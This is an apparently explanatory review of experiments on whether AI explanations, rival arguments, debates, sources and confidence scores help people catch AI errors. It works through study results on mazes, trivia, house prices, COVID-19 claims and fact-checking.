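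NP-complete problems in computer science have a similar gap between finding an answer and checking it. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. No known method does this quickly for every large network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Such a colouring is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a "yes" quick to confirm. The highlighted path does the same for the maze. The parallel is loose, because a computer solves ordinary mazes easily, but the path still saves a person time.

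The person can use the path only to confirm a "yes". If the path crosses a wall, it is wrong, but there may be another way through. To confirm a "no", the person would need different evidence, such as an unbroken wall that separates the entrance from the exit.

If a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the case alone when it isn't, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h,

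where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. With an AI that is right 60% of the time and an h of 50%, the team gets 80% right. The team beats the AI whenever the person can solve some of the cases it gets wrong. It beats the person whenever the AI solves some that the person would have missed. Even an AI that is worse than the person can therefore help.

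### Why a highlight seldom settles the answer

Fok and Weld compare two explanations that look alike. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in an encyclopaedia article that says so. A reader who trusts the encyclopaedia needs nothing else to check the answer. In the other, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. As in the kettle review, the complaint comes later, so the reader has to read the rest to check the label, which is as much work as labelling the review without the AI.

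An explanation of a reoffending prediction may list three earlier offences as the main reason. A judge can confirm that number in the file, but the file can't show what the defendant will do over the next two years.

An obviously bad reason doesn't show whether the answer is right, either. Even a reader who correctly treats it as a warning still has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

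### Testing the theory against 29 studies

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They mark whether the explanations enabled verification and whether the team of person and AI did better than either alone:

| Explanation allowed checking | Team beat both | Team beat both, but also did so without explanations | Team did not beat both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
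| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes are trivia quizzes, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people worked on interactively with a language model. The 24 other tasks include most of those in early experiments on explanations, such as detecting fake hotel reviews and predicting incomes and reoffending.

Fok and Weld put a star on the three cases in the middle column, which include the reviews and law-school questions used by Bansal and colleagues. They don't credit the explanations with these successes, because people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Counting them would raise the score for uncheckable explanations from none in 24 to three in 24, still far below the five in five for checkable ones.

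The other entries are a bigger worry, because Fok and Weld describe no procedure for deciding which explanations enabled verification, such as asking raters who didn't know the results. Two of their entries show how much room there was for judgment. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people question an unreliable language model about hard multiple-choice questions, some on long texts, and they did better than the model or than they did unaided. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people written arguments about long texts, and the arguments didn't help. Fok and Weld marked the first as allowing verification and the second as not. This is defensible, because a reader can ask a chat model to back up a claim. But if the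 results had come out the other way, someone could have argued that fixed arguments are easier to check than a conversation.

Some of the five successes also fall short of the standard that Fok and Weld apply to the starred cases. Bowman and colleagues compared the team with the model alone and with unaided people, so their result doesn't separate the value of the model's explanations from the value of its answers. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), another of the five, likewise studied back-and-forth exchanges rather than an explanation attached to an answer.

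In the Wikipedia study, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), participants only accepted or rejected answers from an AI that was right half the time. Nobody answered the questions alone, so the study can't show that people did better with the AI than without it. Hearing a sentence from the source did help participants judge answers better than hearing the AI's confidence. But the researchers had removed questions where the AI was right and its explanation failed to support the answer, and the explanations still often misled people into accepting wrong answers.

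In the trivia study *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) showed people the AI's best guesses with scores, retrieved passages and highlighted keywords. Experienced quiz players could confidently overrule the AI when it was wrong, while novices trusted it too much. Experienced players could therefore check the answer much better than novices using the same explanation. Fok and Weld accept that checking an answer requires knowledge of the task, but a table with one mark per study can't show this.

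The table also leaves out a relevant study by Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023), which Fok and Weld cite in their text as showing that explanations can expose a model's errors well enough for a person and the model together to outperform either alone. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), the study tested predictions from tables of facts and from text, and overall performance improved only when people saw examples, not highlights. One of the tasks was predicting incomes, which Fok and Weld elsewhere list as a task where explanations allow no verification.

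### Weighing the cost of a check

The maze study is better evidence than the table because it directly varied the effort needed to check an answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh this effort, not always consciously, against what they stand to gain.

Suppose someone earns 50 cents for every maze they get right, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If they accept every answer, they lose 50 cents on a fifth of the mazes, or 10 cents per maze on average, so checking is worth at most that much. If they earned one cent per maze, checking would be worth at most a fifth of a cent. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, it would be worth at most one cent per maze, even at the higher rate. A good explanation makes checking easier without changing these benefits.

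The researchers ran five experiments in which a total of 731 online participants solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and the AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone had been right 83.5% of the time. The mazes were small (10 by 10 cells), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

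Vasconcelos and colleagues report their effects as model coefficients, which appear to be differences in log-odds. On that assumption, they convert to these ratios, which say how many times higher the odds of accepting a wrong answer were in the first condition than in the second:

| Conditions compared | Maze | Ratio of odds | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only, highlighted path | Small | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
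| Answer only, highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Answer only, highlighted path | Large | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written directions, highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written directions, highlighted path | Large | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| One-cent reward, 50-cent reward | Large | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

If people accepted 60% of the wrong answers without an explanation, a ratio of 5.7 would mean that they accepted about 21% with one.

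In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the large mazes. People's accuracy there also rose, which suggests they hadn't just become more suspicious of every answer. The researchers predicted no effect in the small mazes, because people can solve those at a glance, and they count this prediction as confirmed. But the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. They also predicted an effect in the medium mazes and didn't find one, though the estimate was in the expected direction.

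The second experiment gave another 170 people the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path, and no different from overreliance with the answer alone. The two explanations contain exactly the same information, so the difference must come from the effort of using them. The written directions also didn't make people more trusting, as they might have if any explanation were persuasive.

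Vasconcelos and colleagues then tried to make errors in the large mazes as obvious as possible. Fifteen people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted none of the wrong answers in roughly 45 decisions, about three each. This shows that people reject an answer once they know it is wrong. The design itself is less promising, because a system that could detect the crossed wall could also correct its answer. Another 16 people saw a path that stopped at the wall. This reduced overreliance compared with the answer alone, but not clearly compared with an ordinary highlighted path.

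In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers in the 50-cent half. To measure how much people valued an explanation, the last experiment let 76 people give up part of a 100-credit reward to see one. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents, so people valued the saved effort only a little.

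These results support the cost-benefit account, but under favourable conditions, because the path shown was always valid when the answer was right and visibly impossible when it was wrong. Real explanations can look sound when the answer is wrong and be flawed when it is right. The researchers also mention a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. For people under that much time pressure, even a short check can take too long.

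Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier registered two studies of questions about Wikipedia text, with the AI's answer highlighted in the passage. Fok and Weld use this kind of explanation as a model of verifiability. The studies found no large effect and were stopped early. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that even the harder version, with five paragraphs, was too easy, because people could skim the text for the answer. At least 17 of 57 participants in one group described skimming, scanning or searching. If so, an explanation must make checking the answer take much less effort than solving the task. The cost-benefit account can explain the failure, but only by revising the estimate of the task's difficulty afterward, and predictions about new tasks will be unreliable until someone measures the effort of checking and solving in advance.

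### Arguments that allow a partial check

Fok and Weld said that the written rationales for law-school questions don't let people verify the answers. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the retitled paper by Cohen and colleagues, written explanations helped students recover from more of the AI's mistakes on such questions. Either the theory is wrong or these explanations allowed more checking than most rationales do.

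The second possibility seems more likely, and a variant of the maze shows why. Suppose the person has to say which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing a path to the AI's chosen exit won't help much, because it doesn't show how far away the other two are, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit will help. (In a maze with loops, the person would still have to trust that each path is the shortest.) A law-school question also asks for the best of several options. A rationale for one option can't show that the others are worse, but Cohen and colleagues gave students a note on every option. So the result fits the theory quite well, though nobody had predicted it.

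The researchers in that experiment chose the questions so that the AI would be wrong on 40% of them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a language model answered every question on an official test correctly. Few people would think it worthwhile to check each answer from an AI that accurate.

Refuting a written argument is usually easier than confirming one. To confirm an argument, a reader has to check every step and make sure nothing is missing, but a single false step is enough to refute it. If one step in a ten-step argument is false, a reader who checks three steps at random will find it 30% of the time.

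An answer can be right even if the argument for it contains a false step, but checking for false steps can still be very useful. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and readers find a false step in 60% of the arguments for wrong answers and 10% of those for right ones (the figures are invented). Before the reader checks the argument, the odds that the answer is right are 4 to 1. If the reader finds a false step, the odds fall to 4 × 10/60 = 0.67, a probability of 40%. If the reader finds none, they rise to 4 × 90/40 = 9, a probability of 90%.

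Some explanations that aren't arguments can also let people partly check an answer. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, the pictures of similar plates could reveal a mistake without establishing how much fat the food contained.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how well a model's justifications help people check its answers. A rater judges whether each answer is right, first without the justification and then with it. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first judgment was correct. The score is the rater's accuracy with the justification, averaged equally over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer therefore scores 50%, even if the model is nearly always right.

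The researchers used language models as raters in most tests, after comparing them with 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. They could evidently work out most of the answers themselves, so a justification saved them little effort. Language models answering without reasoning of their own improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given a justification, as the cost-benefit account predicts for a reader who finds the task hard.

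Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score lowest on how easy their justifications were to check, mainly because raters had more trouble recognising their wrong answers. In one small model, training on preferences between outputs reduced raters' success on the hardest wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 71.7% to 60.2%. These were the answers that raters had misjudged without a justification. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

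An explanation can also be quick to read without being quick to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge data that an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let people decide quickly but made them less likely to notice errors.

### Forecasts and other answers nobody can check

An explanation can't verify a forecast at the time of the decision, but it may let a reader catch a false premise, such as an extra zero in a loan applicant's income. Even if all the facts are right, the AI can't determine whether the applicant will repay or default.

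Psychologists who study human groups make a similar distinction. They call a solution demonstrable if the person who has it also has the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others, and the others know enough to recognise it. Fok and Weld cite 1986 work by Laughlin and Ellis in which one member with the right answer was enough for a group to solve a mathematical problem. On matters of judgment, where nobody can demonstrate an answer, a group can only try to reach agreement. Fok and Weld place loan decisions and predictions of reoffending in this category.

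Their objection to judging reliance by results also matters most in such tasks. They call the usual standard outcome-graded reliance. Under their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, a person should defer to the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that each of 100 borrowers has an 80% chance of repaying, and recommends approving them all. Someone with no other information should accept every recommendation. If 20 borrowers then default, this person has accepted 100% of the AI's wrong answers by the outcome-graded standard, even though they made no mistake by the strategy-graded one.

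The two standards coincide when an answer is checkable. A person who has traced a valid path to the exit knows the AI is right, so accepting its answer is both the best strategy and the correct decision.

A person who can't check an AI's answer can still use other information to decide when to rely on it. The AI's track record can show whether it or the person is usually better, but always following the better one does no better than that one alone. Features of the case can help more. For example, Fok and Weld describe photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. The type of answer can also help: if an AI's "yes" answers are seldom wrong, a person can accept those and examine only its "no" answers.

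None of these strategies requires an explanation, but each depends on a good estimate of how accurate the AI and the person are in different kinds of cases. Fok and Weld concede that if people misjudge this, following the strategy could lower the team's accuracy. Researchers face the same difficulty when they apply the standard, because a single outcome doesn't show how likely the AI was to be right, so they have to estimate that from many similar cases.

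## Explanations that argue for and against an answer

Readers can't immediately check a forecast or a matter of judgement, but they can compare arguments for different answers. If a language model can argue fluently for any answer, one good argument is weak evidence that its answer is right. But if the model argues even slightly better for right answers than for wrong ones, a reader who sees an argument for each may notice the difference.

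### What a comparison adds

Take a question with two possible answers. As in the earlier invented example, suppose readers find the AI's argument convincing for 90% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. The AI now argues for both answers, and the quality of one argument doesn't depend on the quality of the other. The last column gives the results if the AI argues just as well for wrong answers:

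| Arguments the reader finds convincing | Wrong side convincing 75% of the time | Wrong side convincing 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the one for the right answer | 22.5% | 9% |
| Only the one for the wrong answer | 7.5% | 9% |
| Both or neither | 70% | 82% |

In the middle column, when only one argument is convincing, it supports the right answer three times out of four. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 1.2 for a convincing argument seen alone. In the last column the ratio is 1, so comparing the arguments doesn't help people identify the right answer.

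Even in the middle column, most comparisons end in a tie. A reader who follows the only convincing argument, and guesses when there is a tie, is right 22.5% + 35% = 57.5% of the time. A reader who sees just one argument, for an answer chosen by coin flip, can do equally well by accepting the answer if the argument is convincing and rejecting it otherwise (half of 90% plus half of 25% is also 57.5%).

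So the benefit must come from something these figures leave out, possibly that readers aren't that careful. Someone who finds nearly every argument convincing will accept nearly every answer if they see one argument at a time. If they see arguments for two rival answers together, they can't accept both, and their general readiness to accept favors neither.

Impressions also vary in strength. On the bell-curve model, comparing independent impressions of the two arguments multiplies discrimination (d′) by √2, or about 1.4. The gain is larger if something, such as the model's fluency or the subject's difficulty, makes both arguments look better or worse together, because the comparison cancels that shared effect. If the two impressions have correlation r, the factor is √(2/(1 − r)), which is 2 when r is one half. In practice the effect cancels only partly, because readers often know which answer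 the AI recommends.

When there are more than two options, arguments for and against a single answer may not show the reader which other answer to choose. Arguments for each rival answer, like the top-two highlights tested by Bansal and colleagues, avoid this problem. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with another, ideally the one the person would probably have given, but gives reasons only for preferring the AI's.

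### Contrasting the AI's answer with a likely human one

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 people choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice, pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. To predict what people would choose, the researchers trained a model on other people's answers.

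Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The last column is adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Help on the 14 questions | Accuracy with the help | Acceptance when wrong | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
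| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with a predicted choice learned more than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). But they were no more accurate while they had the AI, and they accepted as many of its wrong answers. A fifth group, which saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise, scored 41% afterwards, compared with 47% for the predicted-choice group. A well-chosen alternative may therefore matter for learning, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The researchers tested people immediately, so they didn't measure how long the learning lasts.

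The experiment was a poor test of whether a comparison exposes errors. When the AI was wrong, the predicted choice used for contrast was also wrong, and usually worse than the AI's answer. People therefore read why one wrong answer was better than another. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

Making people answer first often reduces overreliance, but it didn't here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive than a general one, which may have cancelled the benefit of answering first.

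### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, criticises contrastive explanations because they are still designed to persuade people to accept the machine's answer. Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but hardly ever gives an opinion. Miller proposes that AI should behave more like Prudence, and calls this evaluative AI. The person picks a hypothesis, such as a possible diagnosis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The person can then examine other hypotheses in the same way.

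According to Miller, experts already decide in a similar way. They use intuition to narrow the options to a few and then look for evidence about each. A recommendation can make them fixate on one option too early. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about.

When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. They may feel differently when they have many cases to get through. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

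Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. For every feature and price, the system calculated

weight of evidence = log [P(feature, given this price) / P(feature, given any other price)].

A feature's weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If 40% of high-priced houses are new and 10% of the others are, being new has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price. If the features are independent, a reader can add up their weights.

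One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it concerned. The third saw the evidence about all three prices and no recommendation. The AI was right on six of the houses. "Acceptance" here means choosing the same price as the AI, even for people who never saw its answer, and d′ and c come from the group averages:

| Shown to participants | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | d′ | c |
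| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Evidence for the hidden answer | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Showing people evidence for all three prices instead of the recommendation lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 21 percentage points and of right answers by 7. People were harder to convince but also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They took about 18 minutes overall, no longer than with the recommendation, and the probabilities they gave to the three prices were slightly more accurate.

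This is encouraging, but the design both removed the recommendation and added evidence about the other prices. The group with the hidden answer doesn't separate the two effects, because people struggled to use evidence without knowing what it was evidence for. The results also depend on only six wrong answers.

Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence for all three prices used it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But showing all the evidence can't help if the evidence itself points to the wrong answer. For one expensive house, it strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone with this design chose medium.

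A later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), found no such gain in discrimination. In it, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, sometimes with help from an AI that was 70% accurate. Neither accuracy nor d′, which measures how well people told real themes from false ones, differed significantly between people who worked alone, people who saw recommendations and people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. People who explored the evidence also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

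The designs did affect the threshold. Compared with working alone, a bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives by 0.21. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be due to chance.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but some lowering may have been sensible. People working alone had a high threshold of about 1.16, meaning they missed real themes more often than they accepted false ones. The effects of a bare recommendation and of evidence alone also differ by only 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06 on each.

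### Debates judged by people

In a debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers over several turns, and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Besides letting the person compare arguments, debate gives each system a reason to point out false steps in the other's argument that the person might miss. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

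*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments. The short written debates tested by Parrish and colleagues did not help judges, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues got better results with debaters who could see a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy in this setting.

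Most of these researchers compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer and was right half the time. Judges persuaded by such an adviser often accept wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note that Khan and colleagues' judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, made the same comparison with 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Judges first said whether a claim was true, then questioned either two debaters or one adviser over three rounds and answered again. The AI model GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and could cite reference sources.

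The paper's figures for the single adviser show how strongly one argument can push people. Before hearing from the adviser, judges already agreed with 62% of the right positions that it would go on to defend, and with 39% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they agreed with 84% and 63%. Acceptance therefore rose by 22 points when the adviser was right and by 23 when it was wrong. In terms of the bell-curve model, d′ barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.67, while c fell from about zero to −0.66. (These rises combine the effect of the adviser's position with the effect of its arguments.)

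Judges' accuracy fell slightly with the adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%, and rose with the debate, from 63.2% to 70.1%. A judge with a d′ of 0.67 and no lean towards or away from the adviser would get about 63% right. Removing the adviser's push therefore accounts for only about three of the ten points between the adviser and debate. The remaining points suggest that debate also helped judges tell true claims from false ones. Debate's advantage over the adviser was clear among people with mainstream views (71% compared with 56%), but could be due to chance among sceptics (69% compared with 64%, p = 0.2).

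Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Some read a debate in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each, while others had a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group (p = 0.03) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the single-adviser group.

The contrast between the two groups is weaker than it looks. They started ten points apart, and people who begin below 50% on a two-way choice can improve just by guessing again. Their final scores differ by nine points. If the groups had 92 and 80 people, which would fit the percentages, the 95% interval for that difference is about −6 to 24 points.

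Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, it rose from roughly 48% to 59%, so people do seem to have learned something from the debates. Discussing a debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy further.

### An AI that is usually right

Outside such experiments, an AI usually argues for the answer it favors, and people expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic situation with 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and none had special knowledge of these subjects. The researchers told them that the AI was correct most of the time but not always, and it was right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question a chatbot, and half first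 read AI-written arguments for both answers.

The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. People would have scored 75% by always following the AI. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the gain on those could be too small to raise overall accuracy significantly.

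Some of people's success when the AI was wrong had little to do with evaluating arguments. Across both groups, people ended up giving the right answer in 72 conversations where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

In a second experiment, 106 people saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. They became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This is a problem for debate too, because a judge who knows which side the AI favours may judge that side more leniently. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method like debate helped human judges more than a modern AI arguing for the answer it preferred.

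The results so far suggest that two arguments are most likely to help a judge more than one when the single adviser is often wrong and the debaters can show the judge new evidence. Two arguments help less when people would do well to follow the AI anyway, or when neither argument supports the right answer.

### The cost of balance

The main objection to two-sided explanations is that they can make a good answer look doubtful. In the house-price experiment, acceptance of the AI's right answers was 7 points lower when people saw evidence for all three prices than when they saw a recommendation. Palod and colleagues found a similar drop in their exam experiment when they compared two-sided explanations with one-sided rationales. Recchia and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when the AI was right, but people who read both arguments moved less towards its answer, and their final probabilities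 were less accurate overall. They think the other group's probabilities were more accurate because that group deferred more confidently to an AI that was usually right.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the AI's accuracy. The AI in the house-price experiment was right only half the time, so catching its errors mattered a lot. If its accuracy had been above 76% and people had accepted its answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the right answers they lost would have outnumbered the wrong ones they avoided. The true break-even point is lower, because some people who rejected a wrong price chose another wrong one.

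The same calculation works for the acceptance rates that Rahman and colleagues found on the COVID-19 claims. People would have done as well with the single adviser as with the debate if the adviser had been right about 70% of the time. This assumes that people would have accepted a more accurate adviser's answers at the same rates. They might well have trusted it more, which would have helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

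Hiding the recommendation also hides useful information. In the invented example at the start of this section, a reader who relies only on the two arguments is right 57.5% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time, so is a reader who follows its recommendation. Even when only the rival argument is convincing, the odds that the AI's answer is right fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so it is still more likely to be right than wrong. A reader can take this into account only if they know what the AI recommends and how accurate it is.

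A designer could limit the downside by showing rival arguments only when the AI is unsure, like the adaptive explanations Bansal and colleagues tested. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 191 questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions ranged from expert knowledge to spotting deception. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions set aside for testing, their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% without help and 37.7% for the AI alone.

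Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. No group saw only the AI's first choice, so the experiment can't show how much the second choice contributed. On questions this hard, the second choice will often be wrong too, and then neither explanation supports the right answer.

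## Showing sources, confidence and inconsistencies instead of arguments

An argument from a language model depends on how well the model argues, even if it covers several sides. Some designs give people evidence that depends less on the model's skill at arguing. A source is a document that exists outside the model, such as an encyclopaedia article. The AI may pick an unsuitable source or misreport it, but it can't change what the document says. A confidence score is the AI's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. If the estimates are good, wrong answers get lower scores on average than right ones. An inconsistency is a set of statements that can't all be true. A reader can notice one without knowing the subject, though they may not be able to tell which statement is false.

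### Passages and explanations in fact-checking

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of sources with explanations. In the study, 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Some participants saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant. Others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, which was given the same paragraphs and judged the claims correctly 78% of the time.

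| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 minute with the explanation. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than guessing. Showing both raised the time to 2.7 minutes and didn't significantly improve accuracy over the paragraphs alone.

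We can calculate d′ and c for each group by counting a decision as acceptance if it matched GPT-3.5's verdict, even for people who never saw that verdict. With the one-sided explanation, d′ was 0.74 and c was −0.76, while with the two-sided explanation, d′ was 0.76 and c was −0.23. The second argument made people less likely to agree with GPT-3.5's verdict but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. With the paragraphs, d′ was 0.91, but each group judged only about 70 wrong verdicts, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

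The explanation was also more often wrong when the paragraphs lacked necessary evidence. The search program found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5 was right on 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the others, and people's accuracy also dropped when evidence was missing. So a document from outside the model is not fully independent of the answer if the same search supplied both.

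These numbers are out of date, because a current model would probably make far fewer mistakes on such claims and people now usually see links next to an answer instead of ten paragraphs of text. Later researchers tested links, with many more participants.

### Separating the effects of explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began the research in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by watching 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their comments suggested that explanations, sources and inconsistencies all influenced how much they relied on ChatGPT.

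The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses in advance, using explanations from GPT-4o and links from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. A response could have an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each participant saw each of these combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

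The table gives the acceptance rates, with d′ and c worked out from them:

| Shown with the answer | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

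Explanations mainly made people readier to accept answers, lowering the threshold by about 0.25 with or without sources. Acceptance rose by 11 percentage points when the AI was right and by about five when it was wrong, but the corresponding gain in d′ could be due to chance. Sources had almost no effect on the threshold but helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised d′ by 0.49 without an explanation (95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.79 if we treat every judgment as independent) and by 0.27 with one.

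People rejected the most wrong answers when they saw sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they also saw an explanation. The better choice depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a more accurate AI, adding explanations to the sources would improve their accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues make the same point without the calculation. The explanations would help by making people defer more to an AI that is usually right, but people would also miss more of its mistakes than with sources alone.

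### Who opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one in every response that had any. Overall, participants opened links in 26% of the responses that included them.

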